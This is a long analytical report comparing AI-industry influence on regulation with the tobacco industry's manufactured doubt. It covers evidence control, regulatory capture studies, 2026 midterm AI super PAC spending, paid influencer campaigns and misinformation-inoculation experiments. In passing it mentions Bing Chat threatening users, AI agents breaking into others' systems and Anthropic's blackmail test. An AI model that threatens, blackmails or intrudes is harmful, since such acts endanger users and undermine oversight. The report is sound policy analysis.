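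Google has itself treated funding as a reason to doubt research. When a watchdog group called Campaign for Accountability criticised Google, the company questioned the group's work because Oracle, a competitor, had funded it. The same reasoning would apply to research that Google funds.

### Asking for more evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demands for evidence can delay AI regulation as they once delayed action on tobacco and climate change. They print three quotations that are hard to tell apart with the subject removed, and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill.

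That is a good warning, but it can't show that the people in the third case were stalling, because someone who asks for evidence about a false alarm will sound much like someone who asks for it about a real danger. Casper and his co-authors accept that people call for evidence-based AI policy for many reasons, and they caution against judging anyone by a quotation out of context.

Casper and his co-authors' main argument holds even if no one is dishonest. AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI risk. If governments wait for proof that the risk is serious before requiring companies to disclose that evidence, the proof may never arrive. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document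 and report risks, and they list 15 aims for such rules.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's 2024 AI bill partly because he wanted policy based on "empirical evidence and science". The veto delayed a law on frontier AI, but he also requested the expert report that preceded SB 53, a law that makes companies publish some of the evidence.

### Controlling what outsiders learn

A company doesn't have to pay professors if it controls the evidence itself. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Ezell and Bucknall used the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to sort the ways a company can control evidence into four kinds. The table adds an example of each from tobacco and a possible parallel from AI.

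| What the company influences | Tobacco | Possible parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which research gets done | Lawyers turned down proposals that treated smoking as dangerous | Developers choose which tests to run on an unreleased model |
| Who sees the results | Brown & Williamson kept the 1963 memo private | OpenAI could redact METR and Redwood's summary, and they couldn't say where |
| How far people believe the evidence | The industry called unwelcome findings "junk science" | Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" |
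| Whether it admits the risk | The industry raised doubts "without actually denying" the harm | Microsoft published no report on Bing Chat's threats |

The parallels in the last column are real, but each could have an ordinary explanation. For example, OpenAI has trade secrets to protect, and a developer has to choose which tests to run. Investigators can use a classification like this to decide where to look, but not to establish how often AI companies do these things or why. Ezell and Bucknall also suggest remedies, including protection for whistleblowers and limits on what companies may keep confidential, which would help even if the companies had nothing to hide.

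### Pressure on regulators

The largest claim about AI companies comes from *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which Birhane, Angius and colleagues presented at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They listed 27 ways companies can bend regulation to suit themselves, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and found 249 examples in 100 news stories. The most common justification in the stories was that regulation stifles innovation.

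The 100 stories came from two different samples. Birhane and her co-authors drew 25 from a collection of stories about capture that experts had put together. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation, published around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' stories and 3% of the Reuters stories, so the total of 249 depends heavily on how many stories the researchers took from each sample. The University of Edinburgh's public summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, wrongly describes all 100 as stories about the summits and the negotiations.

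The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each story separately, and at first they chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 stories and had no label in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on an answer or dropped the label. This makes the final list more careful, but it doesn't show that another team would produce the same one. Birhane and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure how much capture occurs.

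Most of the 27 methods have little to do with doubt. A company can lobby against a law, donate to a politician or pay for a political campaign while accepting the evidence of harm. Only a few, such as playing down risks and publishing unscientific studies, resemble what tobacco companies did to the evidence on smoking.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a preprint from November, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, as some scholars fear. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used an AI model to pick out the sources each comment cited. In a hand-checked sample, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their format.

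Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

This is evidence against one part of the tobacco comparison, because companies that wanted to overwhelm regulators with favourable science would presumably cite more of it. Tran and colleagues also see some hypocrisy in it, since industry has called for evidence-based policy and then supplied little evidence. That seems a bit harsh, because "business" in their data means any company that commented, and the companies that cited little may not be the ones that demanded evidence.

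A low count could also mislead because a company may describe its own experience without citing anything, or leave the formal argument to its trade association. The researchers dropped comments shorter than two pages, didn't examine what each citation was for, and couldn't tell whether any citation influenced a regulator.

### The case against the tobacco analogy

The evidence on smoking was far stronger than the evidence on AI catastrophe is now. Surgeons reported a link with lung cancer in 1939, larger studies followed in the 1950s, and researchers could compare smokers with people who had never smoked. No such comparison is possible for advanced AI escaping human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton point out a real problem when they write that there is no past data to calibrate estimates of such a risk. A person could reasonably agree with them and still support regulation.

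This objection is weaker for harm that has already happened. After the summer of 2026, a company that said AI agents never break into other people's systems would be disputing published evidence, including evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic. People use "risk" for both predicted harm and harm that has already occurred, so a comparison with tobacco can be unfair to someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction but fair to someone who denies that a break-in happened.

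Many sceptics also seem to mean what they say. In a 2015 interview the computer scientist Michael Littman compared proposing safety mechanisms for human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss dozens of such arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism*. They argue at length that the sceptics are wrong, but decline to guess whether any sceptic has a hidden motive.

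They do separate "denialism", which dismisses the danger altogether, from "skepticism", which accepts some danger but doubts its size. This sorts opinions usefully but doesn't separate honest people from dishonest ones. Panzer's strategy was to create doubt without denying anything, so the tobacco industry would count as sceptical under this scheme, while someone who flatly denies that AI could ever be dangerous may be sincere.

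Some AI developers publicize the danger of their products, which is the biggest problem for the analogy with tobacco. Cigarette makers didn't publish long reports on how their product might kill people. Hiscott acknowledges this difference but explains it cynically, saying that companies stress the risks so that regulators will rely on them for guidance. Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch similarly thinks that warnings about the future draw attention away from present harm. They may be right about some companies. But if companies are following the tobacco industry's example both when they play down risk and when they play it up, nothing they could say would count against the theory.

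Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge another difference from tobacco: most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They chose the comparison partly because it provokes a strong reaction. Colleagues who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might sway research, and thinking about tobacco helped them see it. The comparison is a fair way to get people to take conflicts of interest seriously, but their reaction to it isn't evidence about AI.

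### Telling organised doubt from honest doubt

Whether doubt is organised depends on how people behave, and both organised and ordinary doubt can turn out to be correct. Four questions help to tell them apart. Did someone hide who was paying or who stood to gain? Did the companies coordinate statements from people who appeared independent? Did they withhold contrary findings? Did they raise the standard of proof whenever the evidence met it?

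It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence when a mistaken policy would do more harm, so banning a product should require more evidence than requiring a report on it. The tobacco industry, however, raised its standard as the evidence grew, so no finding could ever meet it.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, is a good test case for these questions. The article, which Casper and colleagues criticise, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that require major commitments.

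| Question | Tobacco companies | The 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden money or interests? | Yes. RJ Reynolds kept its role in a coalition secret | Partly. Five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article didn't mention |
| Coordination by companies? | Yes, through a joint committee and a shared public relations adviser | No evidence of it. The authors signed their names to a joint article |
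| Suppressed findings? | Yes, including what executives knew by 1963 | Nobody has alleged any |
| A standard of proof that keeps rising? | Yes. They were still asking for more research in 1972 | Unclear, because the article set vague goals |

The five with undisclosed ties included Meta's vice president of AI research and founders of companies such as Databricks and World Labs. A policymaker would have wanted to know about these ties, because new AI laws might affect the companies. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had other affiliations, but it didn't name them. Still, having a stake in a company doesn't mean writing on its orders, and Casper and his co-authors don't claim that any company paid for the article.

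The article also set four goals for researchers and policymakers, beginning with a classification of AI risks. Casper and colleagues complain that nobody could tell when these goals had been met, and that a good classification already existed. Goals that vague would suit someone who wanted to stall, but the article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, and its first author, Rishi Bommasani, later helped write the California report that recommended more disclosure. People trying to keep evidence from the public would be unlikely to do this. The article was a poor piece of disclosure, but on the available evidence it wasn't organised doubt.

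That verdict is less certain than it looks, because outsiders can rarely answer the questions about coordination and suppressed findings without a company's internal documents. Anyone who asked the same four questions about tobacco in 1960 would have found a research committee named after the industry, genuine grants to scientists and a public promise to cooperate. The industry's internal memos came out decades later, through theft and lawsuits. No outsider has yet had comparable access to the AI companies' documents, so the lack of proof that the companies run such a campaign is only weak evidence that they don't.

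## Who pays to shape opinion on AI risk, and what do they say?

Much of the money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation comes from the AI industry. In the 2026 US midterm elections, technology investors funded a political network that wants light federal regulation of AI, while Anthropic backed a rival network that wants stricter rules. Industry and safety groups also paid social media creators. Very few of their known messages disputed evidence about AI safety, and some advertisements didn't mention AI.

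All of this evidence concerns AI directly, unlike the tobacco history, and outsiders can check some of it in election filings. Both networks use super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs have to name their donors, but the nonprofits attached to them don't.

### Leading the Future

The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It promised to support friendly politicians in both parties and to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. Its affiliated super PACs include Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans.

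Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* names Zac Moffatt, co-founder of a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide, as the two people in charge of the new network. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods the network copied.

In a December statement, Leading the Future (2025) said it wanted a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". Reporters at the politics site NOTUS called this phrase a euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Leading the Future's donors want lighter regulation, although a national law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced.

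The network has claimed much more money than its super PACs have reported. By April 2026 it had announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. In July, Citation Needed, a project that tracks election filings, counted $75.8 million across the three super PACs. The rest may be pledges, or donations to the network's nonprofit.

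A few donors gave $75 million of the $75.8 million in the filings. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The founders and their firm gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026.

Donations to the main super PAC then seem to have almost stopped. It had about $51 million at the end of March. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that it had $31.5 million at the end of June, after passing $20 million to its affiliates. Brockman later backed out of giving a further $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg story.

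The nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements about issues rather than candidates. When it launched, Moffatt and Vlasto promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 the nonprofit had about $50 million and was starting a campaign in support of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It also set up another super PAC, Building the Future.

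### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Public First wants frontier AI companies to disclose more, supports export controls on advanced chips, and opposes a federal law that would override state rules. Its structure is similar to Leading the Future's, with a super PAC for each party, a bipartisan one, and a nonprofit called Public First Action.

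Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and was its only disclosed donor as of April. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later put the group's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That half would be $40 million, twice the known gift, so either Anthropic gave again or one of the figures is wrong. If Anthropic gave only $20 million of the $80 million, it still supplied a quarter of the money.

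According to The Intercept, Anthropic gave the money to Public First Action on the condition that the group not use it on elections. But between April and June, the group sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, which was spending heavily at the time on a congressional primary in New York. Even if none of the transferred money came from Anthropic, the company's gift could have covered the group's other costs and freed other donors' money for the election.

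Anthropic's Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. The researcher Molly White told NPR that the hostility between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). That description fits the biggest donors, but some OpenAI employees gave to the side their company's president opposes.

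A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, joined the campaign for stricter AI rules in June. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that the group's supporters include current and former OpenAI employees and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

### Paid posts for American AI

In 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI had paid for a two-part social media campaign. In the first part, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. In the second, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. One suggested script had the speaker worry that China might get her children's personal data and take American jobs.

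WIRED got its information from someone at a marketing agency and from several influencers who had received offers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that some creators turned the work down because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to put politics into lifestyle videos.

Some posts carried an advertising label but didn't name the sponsor. One was by Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers on Instagram. The Insider later found that someone had edited her post to add that she was proud to work with Build American AI. Viewers of the original could tell it was an ad, but not that a group with a stake in AI regulation had paid for it.

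OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no money or other support. Palantir also denied funding them. OpenAI's statement is consistent with the filings, because its president, Brockman, and his wife gave as individuals. But the statement didn't disclose that Brockman was one of the largest donors.

A second investigation covers more posts but has weaker evidence about who paid. On 16 November, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, published Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. Their links passed through a tracking address that the group connects to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators per click or sign-up. Of the at least two dozen campaigns about AI, most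 attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's policy on China and chips, and only three promoted articles that urged caution about AI.

The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend was involved, but they don't identify its clients. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Several other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group with links to David Sacks. Urban Legend declined to comment. Leading the Future's biggest donors include OpenAI's president, so it would be odd for the network to pay for attacks on OpenAI. Someone else may well have ordered them.

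### Paid videos about AI danger

Safety organisations pay creators too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on the condition that 60% of the content they made in that time was about AI's effects on society, which could include effects on jobs as well as catastrophe.

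ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow that got 1.8 million views, and another paid collaboration got 1.6 million. All the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. The article names the sponsor of the paid videos but doesn't describe how viewers learned of the payment, so it's hard to compare them with Strahle's post. SciShow's host, Hank Green, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", so ControlAI evidently didn't require him to share its opinion.

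Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public dislike of AI. He is right that the warnings are well funded. According to the Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take the risk of human extinction seriously. Two of the most influential, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also invested early in Anthropic, so they could profit if stricter rules favoured the company. The article adds that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

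But donors can also pay to spread a belief they sincerely hold, and Sacks offers no evidence that these donors doubt the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, denied that campaigners were raising the alarm to help AI companies, though he thought some were "too cozy" with the companies. Even if donors have manufactured alarm about extinction, it isn't yet the public's main concern. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI, behind jobs and relationships.

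### What the messages say

The table sorts ten messages by how they treat evidence about AI safety. The first six come from Leading the Future's network, the seventh from an unknown client, and the last three from groups that want stricter rules. Three of the ten are public statements or aims rather than advertisements or posts.

| Message | Who paid or spoke | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Texas candidate Chris Gober will promote "American technology investment" to beat China | American Mission | Changes the subject |
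| Investing in American technology will create jobs (Strahle's post) | Build American AI | Changes the subject |
| China could get my children's data and American jobs (suggested script) | Build American AI | Changes the subject |
| America should build data centres while protecting families and communities | Build American AI | Changes the subject |
| New York's AI safety bill is "ideological and politically motivated" | Leading the Future | Attacks motives |
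| "Ideological groups" are spreading "misinformation" | Leading the Future | Attacks motives |
| "Woke AI Exposed" (article that influencers promoted) | Unknown | Attacks motives |
| Florida candidate Byron Donalds opposes overriding state AI laws | Public First | Argues about regulation |
| "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" | ControlAI | Asserts the danger |
| AI billionaires are trying to buy elections | Guardrails Alliance | Attacks motives |

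None of the ten messages disputes a particular finding about AI safety. The complaint about "misinformation" comes closest, but Moffatt and Vlasto didn't say which claims were false. Four messages attack motives and four change the subject, although someone worried about a data centre near her home would think an advertisement about data centres was on topic.

This sample is small, and reporters chose most of it. Even if the ten messages were a random sample, finding none that dispute the evidence would be consistent with as many as 26% of all messages disputing it (95% confidence; 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>). Leading the Future's network paid for television advertisements, text messages and mail in 36 congressional races, and most of that material isn't in the table. Some of the articles that attack "AI doomers" may also argue about the evidence in detail.

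Leading the Future can oppose state laws without denying that AI is dangerous. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, listed "frontier lab safety" among the things a broad coalition could achieve. The influencer campaign hid who was paying, which is one sign of organised doubt. But its known messages didn't make any evidence of harm look weaker, so it was a different kind of undisclosed political advertising.

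Many of the candidate advertisements did not mention AI. Gold (2025) pointed out in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the Gober advertisement never mentioned it directly. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked groups in Texas ran advertisements that left out the technology, under names such as Defending Our Values PAC, which belongs to Public First. Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted by Common Dreams, attributed this to AI's unpopularity, since a group with an unpopular cause does better to talk about something else. That explains Leading the Future's choice better than Public First's, because most voters want stricter rules. Public First may have thought that Republican primary voters cared more about other issues.

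The safety side is more likely to overstate evidence than to dispute it. ControlAI's title makes a speculative danger sound immediate and personal. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said his video about Anthropic's blackmail test flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a change he based on a detail in the company's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. A title like that can mislead people about a safety test as badly as denying its results would. The Inquirer doesn't report that anyone sponsored the video, but Spartz was explaining his method to creators at the Frame Fellowship's event.

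### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Its network spent roughly $8.2 million opposing him, while Public First's network spent roughly $13.2 million supporting him (Bloomberg puts the latter figure at $15 million). The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen paid for a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million more to support him.

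Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher had 39.1%. Leading the Future could claim a win, but Lasher also had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and a super PAC that used money from Michael Bloomberg to spend $10 million on him. According to The Intercept, many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry. Nobody can know how he would have done without the attacks or the larger sum that Public First spent to help him.

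### After 3 November

Both networks became more cautious after the New York primary. The Intercept's analysis of federal records found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and Public First only $1.1 million, mostly in safe seats.

After the vote, Bloomberg reported that Public First had, by its own count, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. Together that is at least $117 million, roughly double the $59 million of direct spending in The Intercept's analysis. The higher figures probably include spending that The Intercept left out, such as state races, issue advertising and transfers to other committees, since last-minute advertising is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

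| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | At least $4.1 million for Darline Graham from Leading the Future and its ally Building the Future | Lost |
| Florida, governor | Over $2 million for Byron Donalds from Leading the Future; Public First also advertised for him | Won |
| California, House | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Won |
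| North Carolina, House primary | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee from Public First | Won |
| Montana and North Carolina, House | Over $500,000 for Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout from American Mission | Both lost |

When Bloomberg published its count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two races still uncalled, as had ten of the 17 backed by Public First. These win rates of 85% and 59% are a poor guide to either group's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It had done the same in the primaries. A CNBC article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported that 25 of the group's first 28 candidates had already won their primaries.

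Graham's loss was the most striking. Donald Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and the two pro-industry groups spent up to $4.8 million there, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Carson told Politico the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But Democrats did well across the country, so Graham might have lost whatever she thought about data centres. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but HR NEWS notes that AI had not ranked high in polls among the issues that decided people's votes.

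Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want, either. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had paid for his advertisements. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" and has said that AI "could also destroy our kids". But Leading the Future may not need many loyal allies. Hunt pointed out that an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one.

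## Does funded doubt change what people believe, and can it be countered?

A single misleading message can lower people's estimate of scientific agreement by several percentage points, and a warning beforehand can prevent much of that drop. In most experiments, such messages have had much less effect on what people want done about a problem. Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of climate change. In the main experiments, participants didn't learn whether anyone had paid for the message, so the results don't measure the effect of a paid campaign.

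### A pie chart and a petition

The most useful experiment, reported in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017), sets a true message against a misleading one. To find a damaging claim, the researchers first asked 1,000 Americans to rate six common arguments against climate science. Respondents rated the claim that scientists have reached no consensus as the most familiar and convincing. That claim came from a real petition campaign, whose website claims that more than 31,000 American scientists say there is no evidence that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic warming.

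The researchers then recruited 2,167 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change, before and after seeing the study's materials. Some saw a pie chart giving the true figure as 97%, some saw the petition with its source removed, and others saw both. Two of the groups that saw both also read a warning between the chart and the petition. The short warning said that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided. The long one added facts about the petition, including that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

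| What people saw | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle (control group) | 72.2% | 72.5% | +0.4 |
| Chart | 70.6% | 90.3% | +19.7 |
| Petition | 72.0% | 63.1% | −9.0 |
| Chart, then petition | 73.5% | 73.0% | −0.5 |
| Chart, short warning, petition | 73.3% | 79.8% | +6.5 |
| Chart, short and long warnings, petition | 71.2% | 83.9% | +12.7 |

The petition cancelled the chart's entire effect. The short warning preserved a third of that effect, and the two warnings together preserved about two-thirds. Republicans who saw the chart and then the petition ended up 8 points lower than they started, while Democrats and independents barely changed. With both warnings, all three groups ended up 11 to 13 points higher than they started.

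Other parts of the study's design may explain some of that protection. The short warning also repeated that almost all climate scientists agree, so its readers saw the true message twice. Answering the same question twice within a few minutes may also have encouraged people to repeat the number on the chart.

Still, other researchers have found that political attacks can cancel the effect of a consensus message. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports a 2014 experiment with 1,329 Americans in which politicising the science weakened that effect for nearly all partisans.

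### One expert from each side

Journalists who mean no harm can also spread doubt through false balance, which is presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether false balance misleads people who have the correct figures in front of them.

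In his main experiment, 393 Americans saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. The economists nearly all agreed with each other on two statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules. They were split on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). In half of the conditions, participants also saw one clearly labelled comment from an economist on each side.

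When nearly all the economists agreed, people who read the two comments thought there was less agreement than people who saw only the percentages did. They were also less sure that there was enough agreement to guide government policy. When the economists were split, the comments made little difference.

Koehler suggests several reasons. People may not allow enough for how a comment was selected, even when they know it represents 2% of the panel. Seeing one expert on each side may also make them think the whole field is evenly split.

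### Does it change what people want done?

A campaign against regulation needs people to oppose a law, or at least to stop demanding one. Researchers dispute whether doubt about expert agreement has either effect.

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found in a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans that hearing about even a small minority of sceptical scientists reduced support for environmental policy. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, from which Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people normally assume scientists are almost unanimous. That can't be true of climate change, since the average person in the pie-chart experiment began by guessing that about 72% of scientists agreed. People may assume scientists agree about an unfamiliar problem and lose that assumption after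 years of hearing the argument.

*“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes* reports another experiment, in which 2,600 Americans read about an invented dispute over a subject such as dietary salt or dark matter. The share of scientists on one side ranged from none to all. This split affected how much agreement people thought there was among the scientists, but had less effect on their attitudes to the subject.

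The largest test measured the effect of telling people about the scientific consensus rather than attacking it. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with 10,527 participants, found that the message substantially corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement (d = 0.47). The message changed their own beliefs about climate change only slightly (d between 0.06 and 0.10) and had no direct effect on support for public action.

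Some researchers call perceived agreement a "gateway belief", meaning that when it changes, other beliefs and eventually policy support follow. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* disputes this. It reanalyses a study by van der Linden and others and reports that people who saw the consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their climate beliefs or support for action. The 27-country result lies between the two positions, because beliefs changed, but so little that a smaller study could easily miss it.

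If attacking a consensus works like announcing one, a campaign of doubt could make experts look divided without changing many votes. Aklin and Urpelainen's result is a reason not to assume that few votes would change, especially on a new issue.

### Exposing the technique

Inoculation, named by analogy with vaccines, means warning people about a misleading argument or technique before they meet it. People hear that someone may try to mislead them, then see a weakened example of the argument and its refutation, so they have a reply ready for the real one. *Citizens Versus the Internet* distinguishes this from debunking, which comes after people have heard the false claim.

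The long warning about the petition refuted one claim. A warning about a technique could be more useful, because nobody can predict every claim a campaign will make. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested this in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* by using the tobacco industry as an example to prepare people for misinformation about climate change.

In one of the two experiments, with 392 Americans, the warning showed an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians said that Lucky Strike cigarettes were "less irritating". It explained that advertisers cite large numbers of people without relevant expertise to create a false impression of expert support, and that opponents of climate science do something similar. The warning didn't mention the petition, which some participants then read.

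| What people read | Average estimate of scientific agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.5% |
| Petition | 44.5% |
| Tobacco warning | 50.4% |
| Tobacco warning, then petition | 51.6% |

Averaged over people who had and hadn't read the warning, the petition had no statistically significant effect, but that average includes the people the warning was supposed to protect. Among those who hadn't read it, the 10-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The petition mainly affected strong supporters of free markets, and the warning removed this difference.

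The other experiment, with 714 Americans, used a news article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal space. The article lowered the average estimate of agreement among climate scientists from 68.9% to 63.5%. When people read about how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate about smoking before they read the article, the average was 70.0%. The misinformation did not significantly change support for climate policy in either experiment, which fits the pattern in the 27-country test.

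#### How long it lasts

In both of these studies, people read the misinformation within minutes of the warning. A real campaign may start weeks later and continue for months. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review, cites research in which inoculation still fully protected people against climate misinformation after a week. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes the effects as relatively stable, but cites recent studies that found limits to simpler measures such as warnings and labels.

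Even at its most effective, a plain warning doesn't remove all the influence of misinformation, according to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. Warnings that explain the specific way people get misled work better than general ones. A government or charity that wanted to protect the public through an election season would probably have to repeat its warning, and would need to say more than "beware of misinformation".

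#### Does it make people distrust everyone?

One objection to inoculation is that people who learn to spot tricks may start to see them in honest work too. Cook and colleagues provide some evidence against this. Neither tobacco warning significantly lowered trust in climate scientists, though the warning in the news article experiment did lower trust in contrarian scientists.

But people who read the warning about fake experts but not the petition gave slightly lower estimates of scientific agreement than people who read nothing (50.4% against 54.5%). With about 98 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance, though it is also what we would expect if the warning made people more suspicious in general.

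A warning can also make people resist a true argument, because the method doesn't depend on the argument being false. In the mock trials on stealing thunder, a warning was effective against an honest admission. When Leading the Future's nonprofit promised to expose "misinformation" from "ideological groups", it gave people a reason to dismiss safety research before they had read any. Critics who tell the public that companies' warnings are marketing do the same, even when they believe what they say.

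For that reason, a fair warning should describe something readers can check, such as whether a letter's signatories work in the relevant field. Readers who are told "They are paid to scare you" learn only whom to ignore. A warning about fake experts also shouldn't discourage readers from listening to a computer scientist who doubts that AI will cause extinction, because he has real expertise and may be right.

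### Weight of evidence and rebuttal

Journalists can instead use weight-of-evidence reporting, which doesn't require them to accuse anyone. They quote both sides but also tell readers where most experts stand. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement of the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate deniers.

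In Cook and colleagues' experiment with the news article, reading about the 97% consensus first worked better than reading the tobacco warning. After the article, people who had read about the consensus estimated agreement at 86.1%, compared with 70.0% for those who had read only the warning. People who had read both estimated it at 83.9%, no better than those who had read only about the consensus.

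This seems to contradict the experiment in which the petition cancelled the effect of the pie chart. Cook and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the news article only implied that scientists were divided, whereas the petition directly denied the consensus. If they are right, a statement of where experts stand works well against careless journalism but poorly against a campaign that attacks that statement. Koehler's experiment is another reason not to expect too much of such statements, since comments from two economists misled people who had the exact percentages.

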